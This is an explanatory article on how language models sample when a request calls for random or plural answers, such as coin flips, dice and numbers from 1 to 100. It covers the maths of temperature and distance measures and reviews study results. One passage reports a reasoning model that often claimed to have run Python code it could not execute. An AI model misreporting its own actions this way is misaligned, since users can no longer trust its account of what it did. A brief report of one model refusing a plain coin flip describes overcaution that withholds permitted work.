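# How language models sample when the right answer is random or plural

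## When the correct answer is a distribution

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of a text. Software around the network uses these probabilities to draw one piece after another until the answer is complete. Chatbots work this way, and most of what people ask them has a right answer, or at least better and worse ones. But when someone asks for a fair coin flip, "heads" and "tails" are equally good replies, and over many requests the model should give each about half the time rather than always replying "heads".

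An error in a model's distribution shows up only over many replies. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes sending the same coin-flip instruction 100 times, which should produce close to 50 heads and 50 tails. If each request is a separate call with no shared history, the answers are independent draws, and no single reply can be marked wrong. As *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) points out, any given outcome is compatible with a correct set of probabilities, provided that every option has some probability. A person who asks once may lose nothing, but there is harm across users as a whole. In that paper's example, a model recommends the same restaurant to everyone in a city with hundreds of equally good ones.

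A single reply can still be invalid, such as a 7 for a roll of one ordinary die. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tests whether answers are valid separately from whether the model's probabilities match the theoretical ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave valid answers to all ten of the paper's chance prompts, but neither model's probabilities matched the theoretical ones on any of them.

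### Where the target comes from

The target distribution is the set of probabilities with which each possible answer should appear. Sometimes the prompt states them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instruct a model to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Lovering and colleagues give counts from which the probabilities can be calculated. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the model should answer red with probability 99/197, slightly more than half.

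A prompt that names a chance device doesn't need to state the probabilities, because the device determines them: one in six for each face of a die, one in 38 for each pocket of an American roulette wheel. Toney-Wails and Wails ran their prompts with and without words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random", and scored both versions against the same target. The target is less realistic in some scenarios than in others. For a dart thrown at a map, they give every country the same chance of being hit, about 1 in 248, although a real dart would be more likely to hit Russia than Malta because Russia is much larger.

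The target distribution can also be a fact about a population. Jang and colleagues compare simulated survey respondents with the answers that real Americans gave to 100 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. A model can miss this kind of target because it lacks good information about what the population thinks, which can't explain why a model misses a 70/30 split written in its own prompt. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, remove this source of error by writing the shares of men, women and ethnic groups from US census data into the prompt, so that they test only the sampling.

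"Pick a city" does not specify an exact target distribution. Tokyo could come up as often as Reykjavik, or a hundred times as often, in line with its population. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, note that for requests like this the distribution can be implicit and nobody can list the valid answers in advance. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, met the same problem with random first names, which could be drawn uniformly from all names or in proportion to how often parents give them. They chose US births in 2022 and called that only a reasonable baseline. Under any choice of target, one can still count how many different valid answers turn up. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, accordingly separate coverage of the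 valid answers from distributional alignment, which requires a definite probability for each answer. A model that names the same city in every call fails on coverage under any reading of the request, but its distance from a target distribution is undefined until someone chooses the target.

### From logits to an answer

The pieces of text that a model handles are tokens: words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, then

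pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model samples from the network's own probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them and a lower one sharpens them. If a network gives heads 70% and tails 30% at T = 1, the split becomes roughly 60/40 at T = 2 and 80/20 at T = 0.6. As T approaches zero, the answer is always heads. The recommended temperature for Qwen3, a family of open models tested in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), is 0.6. At that setting, a network with exactly the right 70/30 probabilities would answer heads about 80% of the time. A fair coin would stay at 50/50, because equal logits stay equal at every temperature. The recommended settings also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, which can remove a rare but legitimate outcome.

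Software outside the network picks each token, using the network's probabilities and a random number generator. The network then computes new probabilities for the next token. Misaki and Akiba write the whole output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and a random seed, which is a value from which a fixed procedure computes an apparently random result. Real randomness, or at least very good pseudo-randomness, is therefore available at every step, and the network's probabilities determine how much it affects the answer.

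Even for a coin flip, the probability of the single token "heads" is usually not enough to work out how likely a model is to give that answer. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before, and many different texts can carry the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Different answers can also start with the same token. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" both do, so the probability of the first token can't be used to tell which direction the model favors.

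The quantity to compare with the target is therefore the outcome distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define it as

π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over every response y that states outcome x.

The sum includes every wording and every reasoning trace. Many current models reason at length before answering, and Gu and colleagues observe that the reasoning may already determine the sample. If a model reasons its way to heads in half of its runs and to tails in the other half, the probability of the final word in each run, given the reasoning before it, is close to 1. Anyone who inspected only that last step would conclude that the model was certain, although its outcome distribution is 50/50.

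Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible reasoning traces, so most studies estimate the outcome distribution by calling the model hundreds of times and counting the answers. When the model gives a short answer without working, researchers can sometimes calculate the distribution directly, but outsiders may not see every token's probability. Toney-Wails and Wails could see only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so they warn that their entropy figures are probably slight underestimates.

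Two phases of training determine the network's logits. In the first, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. The second phase, post-training, covers everything after that: supervised fine-tuning on example answers; preference tuning, which raises the probability of responses that people or a reward model prefer; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Baldelli and colleagues argue that neither phase gives a model any incentive to sample as a request intends. The first phase rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the training text, so if coins in that text land heads 60% of the time, 60% is the best prediction even when the coin is supposed to be fair. Rewarding the correct or preferred answer, as post-training does, doesn't push the model towards any particular distribution.

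### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two meanings of calibration

Uncertainty about the next flip of an unfamiliar coin has two parts, according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026). Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could remove it. For example, you don't know whether the coin is biased, but a thousand trial flips would settle that fairly well. Even if you knew the bias exactly, you would still have aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or variety in the thing itself. A being that could follow every force on the coin would have no uncertainty left, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that all uncertainty is epistemic in a philosophical sense. The distinction still works well enough for coins, dice and survey populations, because no information that a model could realistically have would reduce the target to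 one answer.

Entropy puts a number on the spread of a distribution. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

An outcome that is certain has 0 bits of entropy, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the two terms are 0.7 × 0.515 and 0.3 × 1.737, which add up to 0.88 bits, so a fairly strong bias lowers the entropy only slightly. A fair die roll has 2.58 bits, and a random draw from a full deck of cards has 5.70.

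Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability. A model that gives tails 70% when the prompt asks for 70% heads has the right entropy but the wrong distribution. Entropy also doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If a coin has the same face on both sides and you don't know which face, your prediction for the next flip is 50/50. Its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin, but one look at the coin would reduce it to zero. Experiments are needed to establish whether a model's output entropy tracks aleatoric uncertainty.

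Researchers use the word "calibration" for two different properties. The more familiar one relates confidence to accuracy. When a model assigns 80% probability to its answers, 80% of them should be correct (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). This property is measured across many questions, each with one correct answer. Lovering and colleagues, and Baldelli and colleagues, also use "calibration" to mean matching a target distribution, which is measured across many draws for a single question that has no correct answer.

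Predicting a 70/30 coin and simulating it require different responses. A model that has to predict the next flip does best by answering "heads" every time, which is right 70% of the time. If it mixed its predictions 70/30, it would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that has to simulate the coin, however, should answer "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes more generally between the probability that a model should give a response and the probability that an event occurs. Good prediction concentrates responses on the best guess, so the first probability can correctly be 100% while the second is 70%.

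*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares questions with one, two, four and six valid answers. As the number of valid answers increased, accuracy rose and measured confidence fell. One of the paper's measures, which converts entropy into a confidence score, helps explain this pattern. A model that spreads its replies evenly over four valid answers scores 0.25, although it is never wrong. The low score may reflect the spread of answers that the request called for.

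### Measuring the distance to the target

The simplest measure of error is the total variation (TV) distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Total variation (TV) distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. A model that always answers "heads" is at distance 0.5 from a fair coin and 0.3 from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, so it has a direct meaning for someone betting on the result.

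For numerical answers, TV distance ignores how far apart the values are. Suppose the target is a uniform whole number from 1 to 10. A model that always returns 5 and one that always returns 10 both have a TV distance of 0.9, although 5 is in the middle of the range and 10 is at its edge. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 2.5 for the first model and 4.5 for the second, because it measures the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is expressed in the units of the quantity, so an error in simulated heights in centimetres is not comparable with an error on a die. Baldelli and colleagues divide it by the width of the middle 90% of the target before they average over different distributions.

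Nobody can observe the outcome distribution directly. With 100 flips, we have only a tally, and even a perfect coin's tally is rarely 50/50. It lands on exactly 50 heads about 8% of the time. *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift* (2026) restates an identity, due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre, for the expected gap between the count of heads and Np, where N is the number of flips and p is the probability of heads. The expected gap is 2ν(1 − p)b, where ν is Np rounded up and b is the probability of exactly ν heads. Here that is 2 × 50 × 0.5 × 0.0796, or 3.98 flips. The TV distance between the tally and a fair coin is the gap divided by 100, so a flawless sampler has an expected TV of about 0.04.

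The floor falls with the square root of the number of draws, and it rises with the number of possible outcomes. Applying the same identity to each outcome in turn gives the expected TV of a perfect sampler:

| Target | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Six-sided die | 0.09 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

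A perfect sampler of numbers from 1 to 100 has an average TV of 0.37 after 100 draws, but the same score would be very poor for a coin. Arabi and colleagues therefore report excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the TV expected of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws, so 0 means as good as perfect. This correction slightly understates the error of bad samplers. If a model's true probability of heads is 0.7 and the target is a fair coin, the true TV is 0.20. The measured TV after 100 flips also averages 0.20, because chance moves the number of heads towards 50 as often as away from it. Subtracting the 0.04 expected of a perfect sampler leaves 0.16. With 1,000 flips, the understatement shrinks to about 0.01.

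Another approach is a goodness-of-fit test, which yields a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would by chance produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. For separate outcomes, researchers usually use the chi-square test, which squares the difference between each outcome's observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and sums the results. For continuous quantities, they mostly use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative curves. Both tests assume independent draws, which separate calls to the model provide. Gu and colleagues reject a model's sampling when the p-value is below 0.05, while Zhao and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01.

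Passing such a test is weak evidence when the draws are few. For a fair coin, the chi-square statistic is 4Nd², where N is the number of flips and d is the gap between the observed share of heads and one half. The 0.01 threshold is 6.63, so a tally of 60 heads in 100, which gives 4, passes. With many draws, the test can reject a coin for an error that would matter in hardly any application. If a coin comes up heads 52% of the time and the tally shows exactly that share, the statistic is 0.16 after 100 flips, 1.6 after 1,000, and 16 after 10,000, which is well past the threshold. Because the statistic multiplies the squared error by N, any fixed error, however small, will eventually push it over the threshold.

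Zhao and colleagues chose the stricter significance level of 0.01 partly because they collected 1,000 draws per distribution and did not want to count trivial deviations as failures. They also report the Wasserstein-1 distance beside each test result. The distance is needed to tell small deviations from large ones, because at 1,000 flips a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and a coin that never lands tails both fail the test.

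## One answer per call: coins, dice and random numbers

The simplest test of independent draws is a single coin flip. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) sent "Flip a coin" and "Flip a fair coin" to six chat models, at least 100 times per model, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Meta's open model Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures up to 1.0. With the "fair" wording at temperature 1.0, the share of heads was 90% for GPT-3.5, 89% for GPT-4 and 81% for Qwen 2.5. Google's Gemma 2 refused to flip until the researchers added the word "simulate", and then gave only heads. People have the same bias, though it is stronger in most of these models. About 80% of people start with heads when they make up a sequence of flips.

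Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 mostly newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. The simplest group consisted of a uniform distribution, a normal distribution and a 70/30 choice between two outcomes. The hardest group included heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy, which occasionally produces enormous values. For each distribution, they made 1,000 separate calls at temperature 1. Ten models failed on every distribution, and Llama 4 Scout passed only on the 70/30 choice. Moving the significance threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 or 0.005 changed none of these results.

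Most of these errors were large. For comparison, a model that always replied 0.5 would have a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.25 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Eight of the 11 models did better, mostly with distances around 0.16, while Llama 4 Scout (0.28), Llama 3.3 (0.34) and Qwen3-32B (0.51) did worse. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model that always replied 0 would score 0.80. GPT-4o did best, at 0.27, while Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse than the constant reply. On the 70/30 choice, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models scored 0.32, about the same as a model that gives the more likely outcome on every call.

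Gu and colleagues found similar results with 1,024 draws per test from Qwen3 and Gemini models. They asked for a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, and a draw from a normal distribution. The highest p-value in their main comparison was about 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the normal distribution. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 failed as clearly as the 8-billion-parameter one. They tested two later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, only on choosing one of four servers with equal probability. Each model picked the server it chose least often about once in 1,000 calls.

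The most familiar version of the task is "pick a random number from 1 to 100". Jang and colleagues sent it 200 times to each of six models at temperature 1:

| Model | Most frequent answer | Share of calls | Different numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
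| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A perfect sampler would return about 87 different numbers in 200 calls. GPT-5.4 falls well short of that but comes far closer than the other models. It also came fairly close to the target when the researchers asked for one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. It gave its more frequent answer in 77% of 200 calls. The resulting chi-square statistic of 4.7 would pass at Zhao and colleagues' threshold. In a separate run on the same target, its TV distance was 0.13, which would fail.

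A model that does well on one random request may do badly on another. Gemini 3 Flash came within six percentage points of 50/50 when asked to flip a fair coin, but when asked for a random number, it returned 42 in nine calls out of ten. The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and they don't all behave alike, so I wouldn't assume the exact percentages hold for later ones.

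### What steers the favored answer

Different models mostly favor the same numbers when the range is small. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes the probability of every number in the range instead of counting draws. In 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and test condition, 3 was the most likely number from 1 to 5 in 30 cases, and 7 was the most likely from 1 to 10 in 28. Agreement is weaker for the range from 1 to 100. In that range, 42 was most often the most likely number, whereas *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested six other models and found that the top numbers were 37, 47 and 73.

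A model forbidden to give its favorite number tends to favor another one. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it never did, but 52% of its answers were 37. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls, and with 7 excluded it gave 3 in 71%. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, it stayed between 0.27 and 0.76 in all 200 calls.

Gu and colleagues suspect that 7 and 42 are favorites because they are common in the training data. Raw frequency can't be the whole explanation, since Lovering and colleagues note that numbers ending in 5 are more common in such text than numbers ending in 7. It seems more likely that the favorites are common specifically where people name a number that is supposed to look random. Coronado-Blázquez likewise attributes the favorites to human habits that the models reproduce.

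If so, the language of the prompt should matter, and it can matter a lot. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which models pick a whole number from −10 to 10. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 0.73 on the paper's randomness index when the prompt was in English, which the paper counts as nearly uniform. In Chinese it scored 0, a complete collapse. Most models in that test favored 3, 7 and their negatives. Scores were much higher for four-digit PINs, above 0.87 for most models and 0.99 for Qwen 3.6 in both languages. A PIN may be easier because a model usually writes it in more than one token, so moderate variety in each token produces many combinations.

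The order of the options also matters. Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favored "up". When the researchers changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favored "left" and "right". The third word in the list was a favorite both times.

Lovering and colleagues separated several such influences by reading next-token probabilities from 12 models, mostly on questions about drawing a colored marble from a bag. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct probability was just over 50%. The OpenAI models tended to favor the more numerous color, while some smaller models favored the first or the second color in the prompt regardless of the numbers.

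These habits changed with the color words in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini tended to favor the more numerous color when white came first in the prompt, and the first color when white came second. With purple first and white second, it put most of the probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, although white was more numerous in half of them. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous color came closer to the right probabilities than any of the 12 chat models did.

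How often the numbers occur in text also had an effect, but its direction varied between models. The researchers counted each number's occurrences in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens, as a stand-in for training data that the developers don't publish. In base models and the chat version of Llama 3.1, probabilities were less accurate when the two marble counts differed more in frequency. In all four OpenAI chat models, they were more accurate (for GPT-4o-mini, the difference in frequency had a correlation of −0.61 with the error). The effect is therefore hard to correct for without testing each model.

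### Reading the target without sampling from it

A model could fail to match stated probabilities because it ignored the instruction. Jang and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. That result alone doesn't show whether it used the probabilities, because it also answered A every time when the prompt gave none. The researchers then swapped the probabilities, and GPT-4o answered B in all 200 calls. It evidently used the probabilities, but only to identify the likelier option.

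The results were similar for other targets. For three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, the first made up 98% of answers. For five options with probabilities from 40% down to 5%, the first made up all of them. When a prompt asked for 1 and 5 with equal probability and never for 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o returned 1 every time, which obeyed the exclusion but not the equal split. It also followed an instruction to always answer 5, the only target for which repeating a single answer is correct.

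GPT-4o seems to have made a prediction when the prompt asked for a simulation, and the logits fit this reading. With no probabilities stated, the logit gap between A and B was 6.5. The 70/30 instruction should have narrowed it to less than 1, but widened it to 14.75. On the five-option target, the instruction widened the gap between the top two options from zero to more than 16.

### Why temperature does not repair it

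If a model's probabilities are too concentrated, raising the temperature looks like the obvious repair. The temperature divides the gap between two logits, so the odds between the two options are

odds = exp(gap / T).

At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o's gap of 14.75 gives A odds of about 2.5 million to one over B. The target odds are only 7 to 3. The temperature that would produce them is

T = 14.75 / ln(7/3) = 14.75 / 0.847 ≈ 17.4.

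OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the odds would still be about 1,600 to one. The same calculation for all four targets on which Jang and colleagues report a gap gives very different temperatures:

| Target | Gap between top two logits | Odds at T = 1 | Temperature needed for the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 43 to 1 | 7.3 |
| 50/50 on 1 and 5 | 9.21 | 10,000 to 1 | none |
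| 70/30 | 14.75 | 2.5 million to 1 | 17.4 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | over 16 | over 8.8 million to 1 | over 55 |

No single setting would work for all of these, and a user would need to know the gap in advance to choose the right one. When two options should be equally likely, no finite temperature can make them so, because dividing a gap never reduces it to zero. Even a mild bias is hard to remove. GPT-4o gave heads in 85% of its coin flips, and if a single token decides the flip, doubling the temperature would lower that only to about 71%.

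High temperatures also raise the probability of every token that isn't a valid answer. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and all except A and B have logits 20 below A's. At a temperature of 1, those other tokens hardly ever appear. At 17.4, each has almost a third of A's probability, and there are so many of them that only about one call in 22,000 would return A or B.

Real models break down well before that. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at a temperature of 1.5 because above it the replies contained too much random text to identify a coin flip. At a temperature of 2, Coronado-Blázquez found nonsense after the number in 10–15% of GPT-4o-mini's replies. Gu and colleagues raised Qwen3's temperature as high as 10. The model increasingly failed to put its answer in the required format and produced more numbers of absurd size, and its samples still failed the tests.

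More moderate temperatures helped little. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemma 3 on all 15 distributions at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and one of the 120 combinations passed. When the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.2, GPT-4o's distance from the 70/30 target fell from 0.31 to 0.21, while Gemma's stayed at 0.32.

Software could avoid the nonsense by allowing only the valid options and then flattening their probabilities. This still wouldn't correct a wrong ranking, because the option with the higher logit has the higher probability at every temperature. In the cases where GPT-4o-mini favored purple even though there were more white marbles, a very high temperature would bring the two colors close to 50/50 but would never make white more likely.

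### Do models lack an internal sampler?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models "lack a functional internal sampler". Part of their evidence is that the same models do somewhat better when they write many draws in one response, where they can choose each number to compensate for the earlier ones. They argue that without that context, the draws reflect only the model's fixed preferences.

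Jang and colleagues describe the fault differently. They think the network only has to supply the right probabilities, because decoding already supplies the randomness. Van Koevering and Kleinberg likewise say that the model must assign an appropriate probability to each outcome and that decoding must preserve those probabilities.

For short answers without reasoning, this reply seems right. A network with equal logits for "heads" and "tails" would be a perfect fair coin without anything inside it resembling a random number generator. The same goes for longer answers. A network can draw uniformly from 00 to 99 one digit at a time just by giving each digit a probability of 10% at both steps. Llama 4 Scout's 70/30 result shows that ordinary decoding produces acceptable draws when the probabilities happen to be about right.

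Zhao and colleagues found that with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, the distance from the target rose slightly as the number of separate calls grew from 50 to 2,000. If the calls are independent and the outcome distribution is fixed, the expected distance can't rise with more draws. The increase must therefore come from chance or from some change in the service between calls, and it isn't evidence of a sampling problem beyond wrong probabilities.

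The argument that models lack a sampler is stronger when a model reasons before it answers. Hundreds of tokens are then chosen at random, and the model needs some way to turn those choices into an outcome with the right probability. Coronado-Blázquez collected reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that show how haphazard this can be. In about 60% of calls, the model considered using a Python function it could not run, and in many of these it claimed to have run it. It also proposed using the current time, its own birthday or the letters of a random word. A single trace could go through up to 40 candidate numbers, and the final answer often differed from the one the reasoning had settled on.

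One trace did contain a proper procedure: flip a coin seven times, read the result as a binary number from 0 to 127, and convert it to a number from 1 to 100. The flips were imaginary, but the conversion would be uneven even with real coins, because it maps two outcomes to each number from 72 to 99 and one to each of the others. This contradicts the claim in the trace that each outcome would map to a unique number.

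Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off to test whether it caused the failures. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B did worse, answering 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. They also measured the probabilities OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, gave each digit from 0 to 9 when answering directly, and found 69% on the digit 3. Reasoning makes the answers somewhat more varied, but still doesn't produce them in the required proportions.

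Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct procedure. It had to write down a random number u between 0 and 1, then choose the option whose share of the interval contained u. With five equally likely options, it chose the option that matched u in only 37.5% of calls. With a 70/30 target, it followed the rule in every call, answering A whenever u was below 0.7. But every u it wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A all 200 times.

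## Many draws or stated probabilities in one response

A model that writes many draws in a single response can see the draws it has already written, which it can't do across separate calls. If a prompt asks for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the first eight draws are all A, the model can write B more often afterward to bring the share of A closer to 0.7.

The correction makes each draw depend on the earlier ones. For example, with a 70/30 target, a rule that always writes the option furthest behind its target repeats the sequence A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A, B, A. After every tenth draw the tally is exactly 70/30, so the TV distance and the chi-square statistic are both zero, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every letter. A tally ignores order, so batch draws need a separate check of whether the earlier draws can be used to predict the next one.

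### How close the frequencies come

Zhao and colleagues also asked their 11 models for 1,000 draws in one response from each of the same 15 distributions. The median model passed one distribution (7%). GPT-4o did best with six (40%), including all three of the simplest. Kimi K2 passed three, and three models passed none. These results are poor, but better than those from separate calls, where ten of the 11 models passed none. On the three simplest distributions, every model came closer to the target when it gave all its draws in one response, and the average Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 0.35 to 0.12.

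Having earlier draws in context doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its later ones. At temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, GPT-4o passed none of the 15 distributions in batch mode, and its distance from the 70/30 target was 0.28, almost as large as with separate calls. At 1.2, it passed four but produced unreadable output in five attempts at each of three others. Gemma 3 passed one at a temperature of 1.0 and four at 1.2. Since a batch is a single response, some of this variation is probably luck.

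The pass rates are also hard to interpret, because both goodness-of-fit tests assume independent draws. GPT-4o's batch for the 70/30 choice had a distance of 0.00004 from the target. A perfect sampler would be off by about 0.012 on average after 1,000 draws, and would come as close as GPT-4o did in only about 3% of batches. The chi-square test rejects only tallies that are too far from the target, so a model that adjusts its draws to match the target passes more easily than a perfect sampler.

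Longer batches eventually get worse. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of draws from 50 to 2,000 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, using the normal distribution and the 70/30 choice. The distance from the target fell at first and then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 draws. They describe the curve as

E(N) = E(N₀) − Corr(N) + Drift(N),

where E(N) is the expected distance after N draws and N₀ is the shortest batch tested. Corr(N) is the largest improvement on that starting point at any length up to N, and Drift(N) is how far the distance has risen above its lowest value so far. The equation follows from these definitions and would hold for any curve, so it separates the fall from the rise without explaining either. The researchers attribute the rise to errors that accumulate as the model continues from its own output.

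A model can generate a variable with the right frequencies but the wrong relation to another variable. In a further test, three models wrote 1,000 pairs of numbers, X and Y, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with a correlation of 0.5. All three passed the test for Y alone. None passed when Zhao and colleagues looked only at pairs with a positive X, where Y should be higher on average. A model that generated Y perfectly but ignored X would have a distance of 0.40 on this check. GPT-4o scored 0.29, Gemma 3 scored 0.40 and Kimi K2 scored 0.53.

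Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 draws at a time. The frequencies were sometimes reasonably accurate for digits from 0 to 9, but not for a normal distribution. The lists also varied widely in length, and some contained more than 10,000 numbers. In a published example, Qwen3-32B wrote a Python program and ten placeholder digits instead of the list.

At the start of a batch, the model has few or no earlier numbers to guide it. Gu and colleagues collected the first and second numbers from many batches and found that neither set followed the target distribution. Batches from the normal distribution always began within a very small range. Asking for a list of random numbers and using only the first therefore has much the same problem as asking for a single number.

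### Right frequencies in a predictable order

One of Gemini's published lists of digits looks irregular for about 40 numbers, then repeats 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0 to the end. Each digit makes up exactly 10% of the repeating part, so the entropy calculated from frequencies alone is the maximum, 3.32 bits per digit. But once the cycle is known, each digit determines the next, and the remaining entropy is zero. In another list, the model moved through several cycles and ended by repeatedly counting from 0 to 9.

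Autocorrelation, the correlation between draws a fixed number of places apart, is a standard way to detect such patterns. For independent draws, it is close to zero at every spacing. For Gemini's repeating batches, it had strong peaks every ten places.

Gu and colleagues also had Gemini draw one number per call, with all its previous draws listed in the prompt. The digit frequencies were fairly accurate and the autocorrelation was weak, but it was slightly negative between draws one to ten apart because the model tended to jump away from recent values. The method is slow because each call has to wait for the previous one.

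The results were much worse when the prompt contained only the latest draw. The model mostly alternated between low digits (1 and 2) and 7, so the autocorrelation changed sign with each additional lag. In two published examples, Gemini answered 2 when told that its last draw was 8, and 8 when told that it was 2. Both reasoning summaries correctly describe the previous draw as irrelevant, and the second gives 3 as the choice, although the model then answered 8.

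Some models repeat numbers too rarely when asked for a short random sequence. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the base model Llama 3.1, and four "aligned" versions of each with different post-training, for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. They counted how many numbers in each sequence repeated an earlier one. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers contain 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The most common count was three for true random samples and both base models, but zero for all eight aligned models.

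Avoiding repeats makes the overall frequencies more even, because a sequence of ten different numbers leaves out only one of the 11 possible numbers. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four aligned models came closer to uniform frequencies than the base model (their chi-square values were 18 to 23, against 29). But avoiding repeats also makes later numbers easier to predict. After nine different numbers from a model that never repeats, only two remain, so someone guessing the tenth has a 50% chance of being right, instead of 9% if the draws were independent and uniform. Measuring only frequencies would miss this and rank the three aligned models as better random number generators.

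People avoid repeats too, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that language models do the same when they write sequences of 20 coin flips. In eight flips of a fair coin, the result changes 3.5 times on average, or 50% of the time. People alternate about 60% of the time. Most of the models averaged about five changes in eight flips, or 71%, even at high temperatures, and at a temperature of 0 GPT-4 often alternated strictly. The models also wrote too few long runs, and more than 94% of sequences began with heads.

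To measure how predictable the flips were, Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a simple statistical model to predict each eighth flip from the previous seven. They scored it by mean squared error, which is 0.25 for a fair coin because the best possible forecast is always 50%. In earlier research, the error on sequences written by people was slightly above 0.24. Most of the language models scored lower, so their flips were easier to predict than human ones. These models are old and the figures are mainly of historical interest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency to jump away from recent digits looks like the same pattern.

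The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models simply recite memorized sequences. When five models were given the start of one of their own sequences and had to continue it, the new flips matched the original ones only about half the time. Llama 3 was a partial exception, since 97.4% of its sequences began with heads, tails, heads, heads. Its flips also depended on formatting. It alternated between heads and tails 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters, but only 38% when it ran them together.

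### Flips placed in the prompt

A model's context can also contain draws it didn't make. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put flips from a biased coin into the prompt and measured the probability the model assigned to heads on the next flip. They tested small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, with and without instruction training.

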